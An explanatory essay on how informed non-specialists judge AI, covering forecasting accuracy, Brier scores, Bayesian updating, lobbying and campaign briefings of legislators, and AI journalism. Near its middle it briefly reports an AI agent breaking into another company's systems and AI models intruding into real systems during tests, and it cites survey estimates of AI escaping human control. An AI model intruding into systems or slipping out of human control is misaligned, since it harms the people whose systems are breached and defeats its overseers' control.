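# How journalists, policymakers and technologists form and revise their views on AI

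## The people, their beliefs and what counts as getting them right

Many people who are not AI scientists now have to take a position on artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists report on it, policymakers write laws about it and software engineers build products with it. Few of them research what AI systems can do or how dangerous they are, so they rely on other people's findings, demonstrations, their own use of the tools and experts they trust. Much of that information is out of date within months. Such a person is an informed non-specialist, meaning someone who follows AI closely for work but does not research its capabilities or risks.

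Journalists, policymakers and technologists form their views on AI under very different conditions, as three invented cases illustrate. A reporter learns at four in the afternoon that an AI company has announced a proof of a famous conjecture, and her editor wants the story by six. She cannot follow the proof, so she calls two mathematicians and reaches one. A state legislator votes on Thursday on whether AI companies must report safety incidents. His three staff also deal with roads, schools and constituents' letters, and he has a lobbyist's summary and an advocacy group's letter that agree on almost nothing. An engineer works every day with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, and he knows from experience which tasks it does badly. When his relatives ask whether AI will take everyone's work or kill everyone, he has an answer ready, although nothing in his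 daily work bears on extinction.

Evidence about the real groups is patchy. Journalists are the best documented. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* draws on a broadly representative survey of 1,004 journalists in late 2024. It found that 56% used AI professionally at least once a week, but only 32% said their main outlet offered AI training. On policymakers, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that many local officials felt underprepared and inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Those answers date from 2022 and 2023, and they may not reflect the views of state legislators. Engineers are hard to classify. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, and counts both academics and developers of applied AI software as practitioners.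 An engineer who only builds with AI could fall into either group.

Journalists, policymakers and technologists differ from AI researchers mostly because researchers can run the experiments themselves, by training a model or testing one before its release. Informed non-specialists get the results afterwards, usually with somebody's interpretation attached. They differ from the general public because they can call an expert and get an answer, and because their mistakes end up in headlines, laws or products. Researchers and the public certainly hold different beliefs about AI. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners, though the figures are rough because the sample came from mailing lists and social media. Where journalists, policymakers and technologists fall between the two groups is mostly unmeasured.

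### Four beliefs that people run together

"How worried are you about AI?" sounds like one question. It mixes at least four:

- What can AI do now? Can a current system find and fix a fault in a large program without help?
- How fast will it improve? How long a task will the best system manage by the end of next year?
- What harm does it do today? How much fraud or false news does it actually add?
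- How likely is a catastrophe, such as an event that kills a tenth of humanity or permanently ends human control?

A good test can settle a claim about what AI can do now, and waiting settles a claim about how fast it will improve. Checking a claim about present harm requires counts of what has happened to people, which often nobody has collected, while claims about catastrophe rest largely on argument.

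People's views on AI don't line up on one scale from dismissive to alarmed. In a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, AI experts were both more hopeful than the public and more inclined to expect serious harm. The survey also covers superforecasters, who are people who forecast accurately in earlier contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, reported that 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 42.0% of the public. A few weeks later, the survey asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

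These beliefs influence one another, which is probably why people merge them. In the same survey, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Someone who changes her mind about the speed of progress should often change her mind about catastrophe as well, though she can still be right about speed and wrong about catastrophe.

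In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast a long list of risks and trends. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Yet over the 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also compared each person's accuracy on those questions with their estimate of extinction risk, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison is crude, because the 38 questions included topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Still, it gives no support to the common inference that people who forecast the last few years correctly must also be right about extinction risk.

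Using AI every day doesn't stop people from misjudging what it does for them now, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from early 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time.

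Beliefs about present harm are similarly hard to explain. *Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (2025) reports that journalists who use AI more often see less disinformation risk in it. The Reuters Institute also found that daily users were less concerned about AI's ethical consequences, but that journalists who did well on a six-question test of AI knowledge were more concerned. Using AI may teach journalists that the danger is smaller than they had thought, or journalists who worry less may be more likely to use it. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show which explanation is right.

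### Calibration and the Brier score

If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove her wrong. Judging her requires many such forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen.

Yglesias (2026), a political journalist, gives a real example, though not one about AI. In *What I got wrong in 2025*, he reviewed 50 predictions, each of which he had given an 80% chance of coming true. If he were calibrated, about 40 would have come true. He counted 34 or 35, depending on who judges, so he was either overconfident or unlucky. If the predictions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get 35 or fewer right about 6% of the time.

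The Brier score summarizes such a record in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful score to beat.

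On the more lenient count, Yglesias had 35 hits scoring 0.04 each and 15 misses scoring 0.64 each, for an average of 0.22. That is only a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by putting 50% on everything. His ten predictions about foreign elections, only four of which came true, averaged 0.40, while the other 40 averaged 0.175. A breakdown like this is often more useful than the total because a forecaster can see from it where to be less confident.

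Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and removes any reward for exaggeration. Suppose a reporter believes something is 70% likely, and her belief is sound. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 90% to sound authoritative, she can expect a worse score, 0.25.

Simpler marking schemes don't distinguish between degrees of confidence. Future Perfect's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) is by a team of Vox journalists who publish probabilities every January and mark them every December. They count a forecast as correct if they gave the event a probability above 50% and it happened, or below 50% and it didn't. Readers can follow this easily, and it is far more than most newsrooms do. But if the event happens, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same mark, whereas their Brier scores would be 0.24 and 0.0001.

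Calibration alone isn't enough, because there is a cheap way to get it. Suppose AI companies announce 100 release dates and 30 of them slip. A reporter who knows this base rate (how often such things happen in general) can answer "30%" every time. She will be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, and no use at all to an editor who wants to know which dates will slip. Now suppose a colleague can tell shaky announcements from firm ones. He gives 60% to 40 of them, of which 24 slip, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 slip. He is perfectly calibrated too, and he scores 0.15. The difference comes entirely from his ability to tell one case from another. (The base rate is still a fine place to start, and plenty of people would do better if they stayed closer to it.)

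### Moving by the right amount

Brier scores grade beliefs after the event. An informed non-specialist also needs to know, on the day the news arrives, how far it should move her, and for that there is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then

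new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI agents will do most of a junior programmer's work within two years. An independent test then produces a result that he considers three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or 43%. If the news is instead a boastful press release that the company would have issued whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and he should stay at 20%.

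Small ratios multiply, so ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of only 1.2 each would take him from 20% to 61%. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes a change of roughly this kind, in which a programmer went from optimism about AI to deep concern. Borretti explains his shifts on economics, on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and on control one by one. A "slow, gradual accumulation of tiny little grains of evidence" led him to expect that people will hand power to AI voluntarily. But many of the grains are sightings of AI-written text where he expected a human author. These sightings are not independent, so multiplying their ratios as if they were would count the same evidence repeatedly.

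The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a given change of mind. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people at Harvard before and after an event at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. For someone who starts at 50%, about where the audience as a whole began, a 12-point rise implies a ratio of 1.6. That could be right if the arguments were sound and new to the listener, but it is too high if an able speaker could have argued just as persuasively for something false.

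Now suppose the legislator is at 10% on some alarming claim. He goes to 60% after a briefing, back to 15% after a sceptical column and up to 55% after a reported incident, all in one month. The briefing would need a ratio of 13.5, the column 8.5 in the other direction and the incident about 7. Evidence that strong is rare, and to meet it three times in a month, pointing both ways, is rarer. This is whiplash: repeated large swings of belief in opposite directions that the evidence does not justify. (There is a statistical test for beliefs that move too much.)

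The writer Rutger Bregman changed his view of AI once, in one direction and for reasons he can state, so his change is not whiplash. For years he agreed with people who called AI a con, until he looked up what they had predicted. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) cites a review of 26 predictions by one prominent critic, all but one of them wrong, and contrasts them with a 2021 essay that foresaw AI agents and the mass use of chatbots by 2026. Whether he moved too far depends on the belief. These track records are relevant to the speed of AI progress, though comparing a critic with a notably bad record to a forecaster with a notably good one exaggerates the contrast. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

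Reversing a view can also be reasonable. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote that 2021 essay, had expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) in about 2027, but in late 2025 moved his estimate to about 2030. They call such revisions healthy.

Stubbornness, the failure to change one's mind when strong evidence comes in, can look from outside just like good judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. For 74% of them, the two ratings were within one level of each other. Some of these people may have ignored the news in between, while others may have fully expected it and so had little reason to change their minds.

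### Beliefs that nobody can score yet

All this works best when the answer arrives soon. In April 2026 the Institute's panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best system's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months of the year left.

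Extinction offers nothing of the kind. If it happens, nobody will be adding up Brier scores. If it doesn't, the answer comes very late and says little. Suppose one person gives 2% to a catastrophe by 2100, another gives 10%, and the century passes quietly. The first expected that outcome with 98% probability and the second with 90%, so the quiet century favours the first by a ratio of 1.09, which is next to nothing. Meanwhile the estimates are very far apart. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, as Kestin and Soares report, while their own audience's median answer before the talk fell between 40% and 60%. (The audience had chosen to come, and its question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.)

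Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones, so one has to judge beliefs about catastrophe indirectly. Some checks test for consistency. A person's probability of catastrophe by 2050 should not be higher than her probability by 2100, and her probability of extinction should not exceed her probability of any disaster at all. Other checks concern her reasons and whether she had considered the best objections before she settled on a number. The most practical check may be to ask what she expects to see sooner if she is right. The legislator cannot learn by Thursday which of his two correspondents is right about extinction, but he can ask each of them what might happen in the next two years that would change their estimate, and by how much.

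## Getting a briefing: how policymakers learn about AI

Many politicians who have to vote on an issue have neither the time to question the people who write to them about it nor much idea of what to ask. In the UK, a member of the House of Commons typically employs three to five people, many of whom work on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four staff, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Offices this small can rarely spare anyone to follow AI, so what a politician knows about it depends a good deal on who asks for a meeting.

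### Forty-five minutes with a campaigner

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), asks for a lot of meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. She spoke to the politicians themselves in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14.

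By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed a little over 70 parliamentarians, and she judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Mostly that meant they had occasionally used a chatbot, perhaps for help with a speech. One staffer said ChatGPT could write chicken recipes, and rather poor ones. One parliamentarian assumed that if a company built something unacceptably dangerous, its board would step in. These are impressions from conversation, and nobody tested what the politicians knew. They are consistent with the size of the parliamentarians' offices, and an American advocate she quotes tells similar stories, including one about a congressional district director who wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

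She starts the briefing by showing the politician a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who signed it. If he objects that company heads exaggerate to attract investors, she points to scientists with no such stake and to employees who gave up money to speak. Then she explains that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so even the engineers often can't say why a system does what it does. At the end she asks him to sign ControlAI's own statement.

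This is an appeal to deference, which means adopting a view because people one trusts hold it. That isn't a foolish way to start for someone with 45 minutes and no background. But a list of signatories includes only those who signed, and it doesn't show how likely each of them thinks extinction is. The politician would learn more from the median estimate of 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, which would fit on the same sheet of paper.

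By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed, and by February 2026 ControlAI had over 100 signatures. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 on 5 May 2026 and say that about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

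Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and the signatures show that they were wrong. The figures are weak evidence of how briefings affect beliefs, because a campaign group and its allies are describing the group's own work, without a comparison group. Politicians who accept such a meeting may be unusually receptive, and some signed without having one. Measuring the effect of a briefing would require offering it to a random half of the willing politicians and then asking both halves the same questions. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, but only on how fast they recruited supporters.

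Signing the statement also doesn't show exactly what a politician believes about AI risk. Of its four sentences, only the third, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", predicts any harm. The first reports what Nobel laureates and others have said about extinction, the second lists benefits of specialised AI, and the fourth calls on the UK to deliver the binding regulation it promised. A politician who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and wants AI companies regulated for other reasons could sign in fairly good conscience.

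García Martínez also reports that recruitment became easier after 40 to 50 signatures, because supporters introduced her to colleagues and MPs found it easier to sign when they saw people they trusted on the list. She credits outside causes too, such as sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI. Recruiting through colleagues helps the campaign, but it makes the later names less useful as evidence. If the first 45 signatories weighed the case for themselves and the next 80 signed mainly because colleagues had, the 125 names would represent only about 45 independent judgements.

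### What a click measures

In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff, working with a non-partisan think tank, ran a randomised experiment on informing legislators about AI, though it measured something much more limited than belief. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to a webinar on AI, with one of six messages chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control message gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

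Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30% over the control message, and expert information did about as well. In both parties, messages about economic competition drew about as much engagement as messages about social and ethical harm.

Chance decided who got which message, so the messages must explain the difference in responses. ControlAI's signatures don't support that kind of conclusion. Still, the result is easy to over-read. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 offices in 100 responded to the control message, 13 would respond to a story. A busy reader also has less reason to click on an email about an organisation than on one about AI, so part of the effect may be that legislators are more curious about AI than about think tanks. The person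 clicking may have been an assistant. A click also comes before any learning, so it doesn't show whether the reader finished the fact sheet, understood it or changed her mind in the right direction.

That last gap matters most for stories. Williams's arrest really happened, and a legislator who reads about it learns that facial recognition can put an innocent man in a cell. She doesn't learn how often it does, or whether witnesses make the same mistake more often. The fact sheet might have told her, and in this experiment the two look equally good. (Whether officials weigh statistics sensibly once they have them is another matter, which other experiments have tested.)

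Legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more than poorer ones. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information are therefore the hardest to reach with it. Even a free webinar takes an hour of someone's time, which is harder to spare in a legislature with few staff.

### Before and after ChatGPT

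ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and probably made a stronger impression on many officials than any emailed briefing. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* gives an unusual view of its effect, because the survey put the same questions to 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and to another 504 a year later. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

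One might expect that these officials had become more worried about what AI would do. Yet their expectations for 2025 to 2050 barely moved. Across both years 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected it to increase misinformation, and the researchers found no statistically significant change on any question of this kind. One broader question did shift. Asked about AI's overall effect up to 2100, 37% of officials expected it to be good and 35% bad in 2022, against 22% and 55% in 2023. (That question doubled as the outcome of an experiment inside the survey, so the comparison needs some caution.)

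A large change in policy came with little visible change in the beliefs that might have justified it. Officials may have expected the harms all along and only now thought them close enough to legislate about. They may have followed national politicians, who were suddenly talking about AI a great deal. Or the questions may have been too coarse to detect a change in beliefs. An official who had already answered "strongly increase" on misinformation in 2022 had no way to show that she had become more certain or expected it sooner. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and because it surveyed different people in the two years, it can't show that any individual official changed her mind.

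The year of publicity didn't make officials confident. Over the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, which may be why they weren't in a hurry to learn.

### How party fills the gap

Democrats and Republicans among the local officials expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines how such differences arise in state legislatures. For the paper, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states between late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators, so the survey's results are rough estimates.

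Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something innovators could deal with easily. They disagreed about remedies, with 67% of Democrats wanting formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed about some uses of AI but not others.

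| Use of AI | Democrats who say risks outweigh benefits | Republicans who say so |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

In 2021 the parties already disagreed about policing and defence, but not about self-driving cars. Republicans are unlikely to have studied police software and reached a different technical conclusion. When a question about AI resembles an old question, a legislator already has an answer, so her position on police software may depend more on her view of the police than on the software.

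Party also affects whom legislators want to hear from, which probably matters more in the long run because it shapes what they learn afterwards. Republicans ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did. Democrats were more willing to listen to the federal government, international bodies and academics. On ethical and social questions, though, both parties ranked academics second out of seven sources.

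Jacobson and colleagues also traced how particular laws passed. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor, a Republican, then shifted his emphasis to secrecy, since outsiders could not see how much weight the software gave each factor. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias and unanimously passed a version that opened them to public inspection.

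The argument about secrecy was a good one, but it came from people with money at stake. The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail, helped to draft the bill and testified for it. Risk-scoring software threatens those companies because it could let more defendants go home without bail. A representative of Idaho's criminal defence lawyers objected that the bill would delay bail reform over a theoretical problem while the existing system did real harm to people without money. A legislator who had heard only from the Coalition would have learned something true about algorithms but little about how the bill might affect defendants.

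In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing or sought drastic changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics testified in favour of a Colorado bill to limit facial recognition in policing and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have contributed to that support, but two cases can't isolate their effect, because the second bill dealt with government's own use of AI and the people who would use the technology disagreed among themselves.

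### People who already work on AI policy

Local officials and most legislators deal with AI as one subject among dozens. AI is much more central to the work of the national security practitioners questioned by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 practitioners, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

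The institute invited 350 people through its own contacts and their suggestions, so the sample isn't representative and probably leans towards people who already find AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in it, has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Neither fact makes the answers wrong, but both mean that nobody should quote the results as what "the national security community" thinks.

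The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI well beyond human level was 2038, although twenty people said it would never come. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

Respondents were less alarmed about catastrophe. About a quarter (26%) gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing millions, or else they read "outside human control" broadly enough to include an agent that escapes control for only a few hours. An official who quotes the 33% should say which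 of these she means.

In the survey's most quotable result, 61% put the actual risk of catastrophe at or above the limit they thought society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. But only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit, so the 61% is about 34 people, fewer than a third of all respondents. The answers were also ranges. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, while 16% put both in the same range and may well think the risk is somewhat below their limit. The solid finding is that about 25 people think the world is running more risk than it should. The report's foreword attributes this view to "a majority of respondents".

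*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the survey's launch that respondents were "very confident" of AI escaping human control within a decade. Their median estimate was 33%, which is closer to the opposite. She may have been thinking of the 87% who gave at least a 10% chance, a striking figure that still doesn't show confidence. She led the survey, so she is unlikely to have been unaware of the results. Such errors tend to happen when someone condenses a long report into a few spoken sentences, and many policymakers will hear only that summary.

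Several respondents said the government lacks its own technical staff and can't test AI systems independently, so it has to accept what vendors tell it. One warned that this gap can make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims" and let companies shape policy for profit. Some thought officials believe marketing about systems that fail in security work. Others thought officials badly underestimate the pace of progress ("We are fighting the war of 2023 still"). Both complaints can be true, because an office that can't run its own tests can overestimate AI in some ways and underestimate it in others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say how many people raised these points, so it is hard to know how widely respondents share them.

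The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described the same worry as a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. It also noted that respondents agreed little on those rules. Roughly a quarter wanted federal requirements across all sectors, 31% wanted separate requirements for each sector, and 36% wanted a mixture.

The survey's timing also matters. It opened just after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and Project Glasswing, the security initiative around it. It closed just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some respondents remarked that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, but a single survey can't show how much of that was due to Mythos, or how the same people would have answered in August.

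### What each route leaves out

Companies have the most access, at least to ministers. Using government disclosures, lgonza counts 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and a company's staff know its products best. But a lobbyist has little reason to mention a test that went badly, or the harm a product does to people who aren't customers. Lobbyists may also ask for regulation, as in Idaho, so it is more useful to ask what whoever gives a briefing stands to gain than to check whether they are from "industry".

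Campaigners tend to leave out disagreement. ControlAI's statement is more balanced than those of many campaigns, since it acknowledges that specialised AI helps science and medicine. But the group's briefings are designed to be memorable and to get a signature, and discussing probabilities, dissenting experts and the downsides of a ban doesn't help with either.

The International AI Safety Report is meant to inform policymakers rather than lobby them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They address policymakers who face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. For each risk, they point out where the evidence is thin, something lobbyists and campaigners seldom volunteer.

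Most of the report's omissions are deliberate. It makes no policy recommendations and is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. A city council that wants to know whether its hiring software discriminates will need another source. The main text is about 150 pages long, so a legislator with three staff will read at most the three-page summary.

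The report's age is a bigger problem. It came out in February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. According to its summary, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. If "reliably" means something close to 80%, a legislator who relied on the report that month would have underestimated the length of tasks agents could complete by a factor of about six. The report also concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for an irreversible loss of control. A reader in August, after AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, would have wanted to know whether that conclusion still held. Shorter updates between editions help, though AI still changes faster than the report does. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), for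 example, covered technical safeguards and risk management in November 2025.

Staff and colleagues pass on what they learned from others, usually without the numbers and the doubts. A good staffer can restore some of that by noting where each claim came from, if she has time. A colleague knows what a politician can do with the information, but he is likely to belong to the same party and so to have listened to the same people.

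A chatbot can answer as many questions as a policymaker's office has, and it isn't paid to lobby. It may well be the best briefing a small office can get on basics such as what a data centre is or what an AI agent does. But Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems still fabricate information, and cite early evidence that people who rely on them tend to accept the output without enough scrutiny. A chatbot may also miss recent events if it doesn't search for them, and a loaded question can easily produce a biased answer. A safer use is to paste in a lobbyist's summary and ask which of its claims need a source.

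A politician who uses all of these routes can still end up with less evidence than she thinks. In early 2025 the UK's technology secretary cited the first International AI Safety Report in a speech on the danger of losing control of AI. ControlAI recommends both the report and the speech as material for briefings. By 2026 its British subscribers had used its email tool to send politicians more than 10,000 emails. An MP could therefore hear about loss of control from a minister, a campaigner, a colleague the campaigner had briefed and a constituent, and think she had four independent sources when most of what they told her came from one report and one campaign.

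The legislator voting on Thursday has two documents that disagree on almost everything, which suggests that they don't share a source. One of his staff could call the lobbyist and ask which incidents his clients disclosed last year without being legally required to. She could also call the advocacy group and ask it to name an incident that the public would have learned about sooner if the bill had been in force.

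## Judging a claim for publication: how journalists weigh AI news

The reporter who hears at four o'clock that an AI company has proved a famous conjecture could ask the company the same sort of questions that the legislator's staff might ask the lobbyist. But she has only two hours, and her story will go out under a headline that somebody else may write. It will also be one of many stories about AI. The JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 articles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, or about 225 a day.

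### Who gets the call

AI coverage has long tended to focus on companies. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry's new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives or other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Journalists and commentators rarely asked whether a product that used AI was the best solution to the problem it addressed.

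An extreme example is a 1,500-word feature that The New York Times published in December 2019 about a classroom product called Bakpax. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan identified 19 problems with the feature. Nearly all the sources were company spokespeople, and the writer borrowed freely from the company's publicity. The writer also played down the work of teachers, who kept the system running by developing and digitising assignments. Bakpax closed in May 2022.

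All this predates ChatGPT, and newer work finds less promotional coverage, at least in the most prestigious newspapers. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three leading US dailies and found a mostly cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

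Quoting one independent source may make a story more sober, but the study doesn't establish this, because articles that quote only the vendor are probably often about product launches, which might sound cheerful whoever else the reporter called. Nor does the study show that the British findings are out of date, since a newspaper can sound cautious and still take most of its facts from companies. Vicsek and her colleagues judged tone in three elite American outlets, while Brennen and his colleagues counted sources in six British ones, some of them presumably with few specialists.

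### Two hours and a headline

The company is the easiest source for a reporter to call. Its press office is ready for questions and its researchers already understand the proof, whereas an outside mathematician may need a week to read it. Reporters may also have their own motives. In a Dutch interview on the website of the Public Tech Media Lab, the media scholar Tomás Dodds speaks for a group of researchers who think journalists are too enthusiastic about new technology because they fear falling behind and want to stay on good terms with the tech sector. Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which leave more of these stories to reporters who mainly cover other subjects.

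The AI researcher Abeba Birhane says in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* that reporters "just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said".

As a result, different outlets carry much the same story. Anyone who opens three news sites after the next big model release will probably find the articles familiar, according to SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. This is one outlet's observation, not a count, but it matters to readers who check one newspaper against another, because articles written from the same press release amount to a single source.

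A headline can mislead readers even when the article below it is sound. Julia Angwin, who founded the investigative outlet Proof News, admits in The Journalist's Resource's *Proof News founder Julia Angwin on trust in journalism* that "there's a lot of false certainty in journalism". She says headlines can be too declarative, and reporters push their opening sentences as far as they can, partly to win clicks. In September 2019 CNN ran a story headed "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert at the end of the article said that this was the real message. The reporter had judged the study correctly and included that message, but a reader who stopped at the headline would have learned nearly the opposite.

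Newsrooms seem to rarely return to an AI claim to see how it turned out, though nobody appears to have counted how often they do. Corrections are poorly suited to this because they address factual errors. If a reporter accurately quotes a spokesperson saying that a product will transform teaching, and the company closes two and a half years later, the paper has nothing to correct.

### What reporters themselves believe

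No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of journalists when they expect human-level AI or how likely they think a catastrophe is. The surveys in the first section covered related topics, such as disinformation and ethical worries.

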